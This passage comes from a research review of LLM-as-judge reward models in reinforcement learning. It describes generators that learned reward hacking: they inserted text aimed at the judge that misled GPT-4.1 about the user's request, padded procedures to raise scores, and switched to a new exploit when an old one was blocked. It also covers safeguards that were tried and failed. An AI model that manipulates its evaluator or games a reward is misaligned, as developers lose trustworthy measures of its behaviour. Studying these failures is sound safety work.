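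A second Llama model, trained against an 8B student judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers also contained text aimed at the judge, some of which misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for. The two Qwen generators scored much lower on the benchmark, so how well these tricks worked also depended on the generator.

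The teacher's grades therefore helped detect one kind of failure but were misleading about the other. A developer who compared the students' grades with the teacher's would have seen the non-reasoning students fail and could have stopped training near the peak. With the reasoning students, the developer would have seen steady progress and then an apparent breakthrough at around the time the generator found a trick that also fooled the teacher.

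The reasoning students may have inherited this weakness along with the teacher's reasoning, much as How2Judge shares most of GPT-5's errors. There is some evidence for this, because generators trained against the students without that reasoning found tricks that didn't work on the teacher. But the answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so the weakness may be common among language models. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the teacher, and Liu and colleagues didn't report scores from another company's judge. Reading a handful of answers would have revealed the problem, while more grades from the teacher would not.

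### How2Judge as a training reward

Chang and colleagues had better results with a narrower task. They trained three generators to write step-by-step instructions, using How2Judge, the student they had distilled from GPT-5, to pass or fail each attempt. They also used two simple programs as rewards: one checked that the steps were correctly numbered, and the other gave full credit to answers within 20% of the reference procedure's length and less to the rest.

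After 1,000 steps of training, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same outputs. The table shows the share of procedures each judge passed before and after training.

| Generator | How2Judge | GPT-5 (the teacher) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% → 43.5% | 27.1% → 36.3% | 15.7% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% → 48.6% | 32.6% → 41.4% | 20.1% → 28.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 27.3% → 37.9% | 20.6% → 31.7% | 13.5% → 20.3% |

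Given the Liu experiment, the teacher's column is weak evidence, and Gemini's is better. The gains under Gemini are 7 to 9 points, about two thirds to four fifths of the gains under How2Judge. This doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of How2Judge's gains came from reward hacking, since Gemini is stricter and its pass rates rose more in relative terms.

The length reward was essential. Without it, Qwen3-8B scored 67.0% with How2Judge, close to GPT-5's 68.0% on this benchmark, but its answers grew to 1.53 times the reference length. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to length, because they had found earlier that padding a procedure could raise its score. Some of the gain may be real, since a longer procedure can include a cooking time or waiting period that would otherwise be missing. They did not report how other judges scored these longer answers.

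They made three other checks:

- On 12 benchmarks of general ability, the generators' average scores changed by between +0.1 and +1.1 points, so the training did no broad damage.
- Repeatedly training models on the web pages behind the test questions raised scores by at most 6.1 points, and not steadily, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains.
- When they started from less developed versions of OLMo, reinforcement learning added as little as 3.6 points, compared with 20.3 for the fully pretrained version. If the gains came only from learning the expected format, the weaker versions should have improved about as much.

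None of these checks used people. The annotators who had tested How2Judge did not mark any procedures written after this training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a human check can be small. GPT-4o preferred a generator trained with a reward from a probe on a 1.7B model to one trained with a reward from an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts. People who compared the answers blind agreed with GPT-4o in 69 of 72 cases, excluding ties and cases where they were unsure.

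How2Judge was also tested much less heavily than Liu and colleagues' students. Chang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per batch, or about 32,000 over a run if each step used one batch. Liu and colleagues' students graded at least 1,024 answers per step, so the generators had produced more than 700,000 by the time the teacher's grades began to climb quickly. How2Judge may have avoided this kind of failure because its task was narrow and came with reference procedures, or because training stopped before the generators found a way to exploit the judge.

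### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Liu and colleagues tried it at four strengths with the 14B non-reasoning student, and the teacher's grades still fell. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found no measurable benefit from such a penalty.

Changing the teacher's prompt didn't work either. The original prompt already included an instruction to give very low grades to answers written to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues revised it several times to target the trick they had found, but the teacher still didn't detect it.

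Lyu and colleagues tested fixing known flaws one at a time. In two runs, they blocked the kind of answer that the generator had exploited first. The generator moved to another kind, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had more success by making the reward less predictable. It trained generators against GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria, and training ignored a random part of the list at every step. Every 20 steps, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored answers to separate test questions. On medical questions without dropout, Claude's score for an 8B generator peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when training ignored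 about half the criteria, so dropout reduced the decline but left most of it. The experiment also gives some support for periodic checks by another company's model, since Claude's scores showed a decline that the training judge's did not.

Liu and colleagues suggest three other safeguards that they did not test: training judges on manipulative answers, updating the judge's prompt or rubrics as the generator changes, and combining several judges. Combining judges would help only if they had different weaknesses, and the paper's results show that the same trick can work on two strong models.
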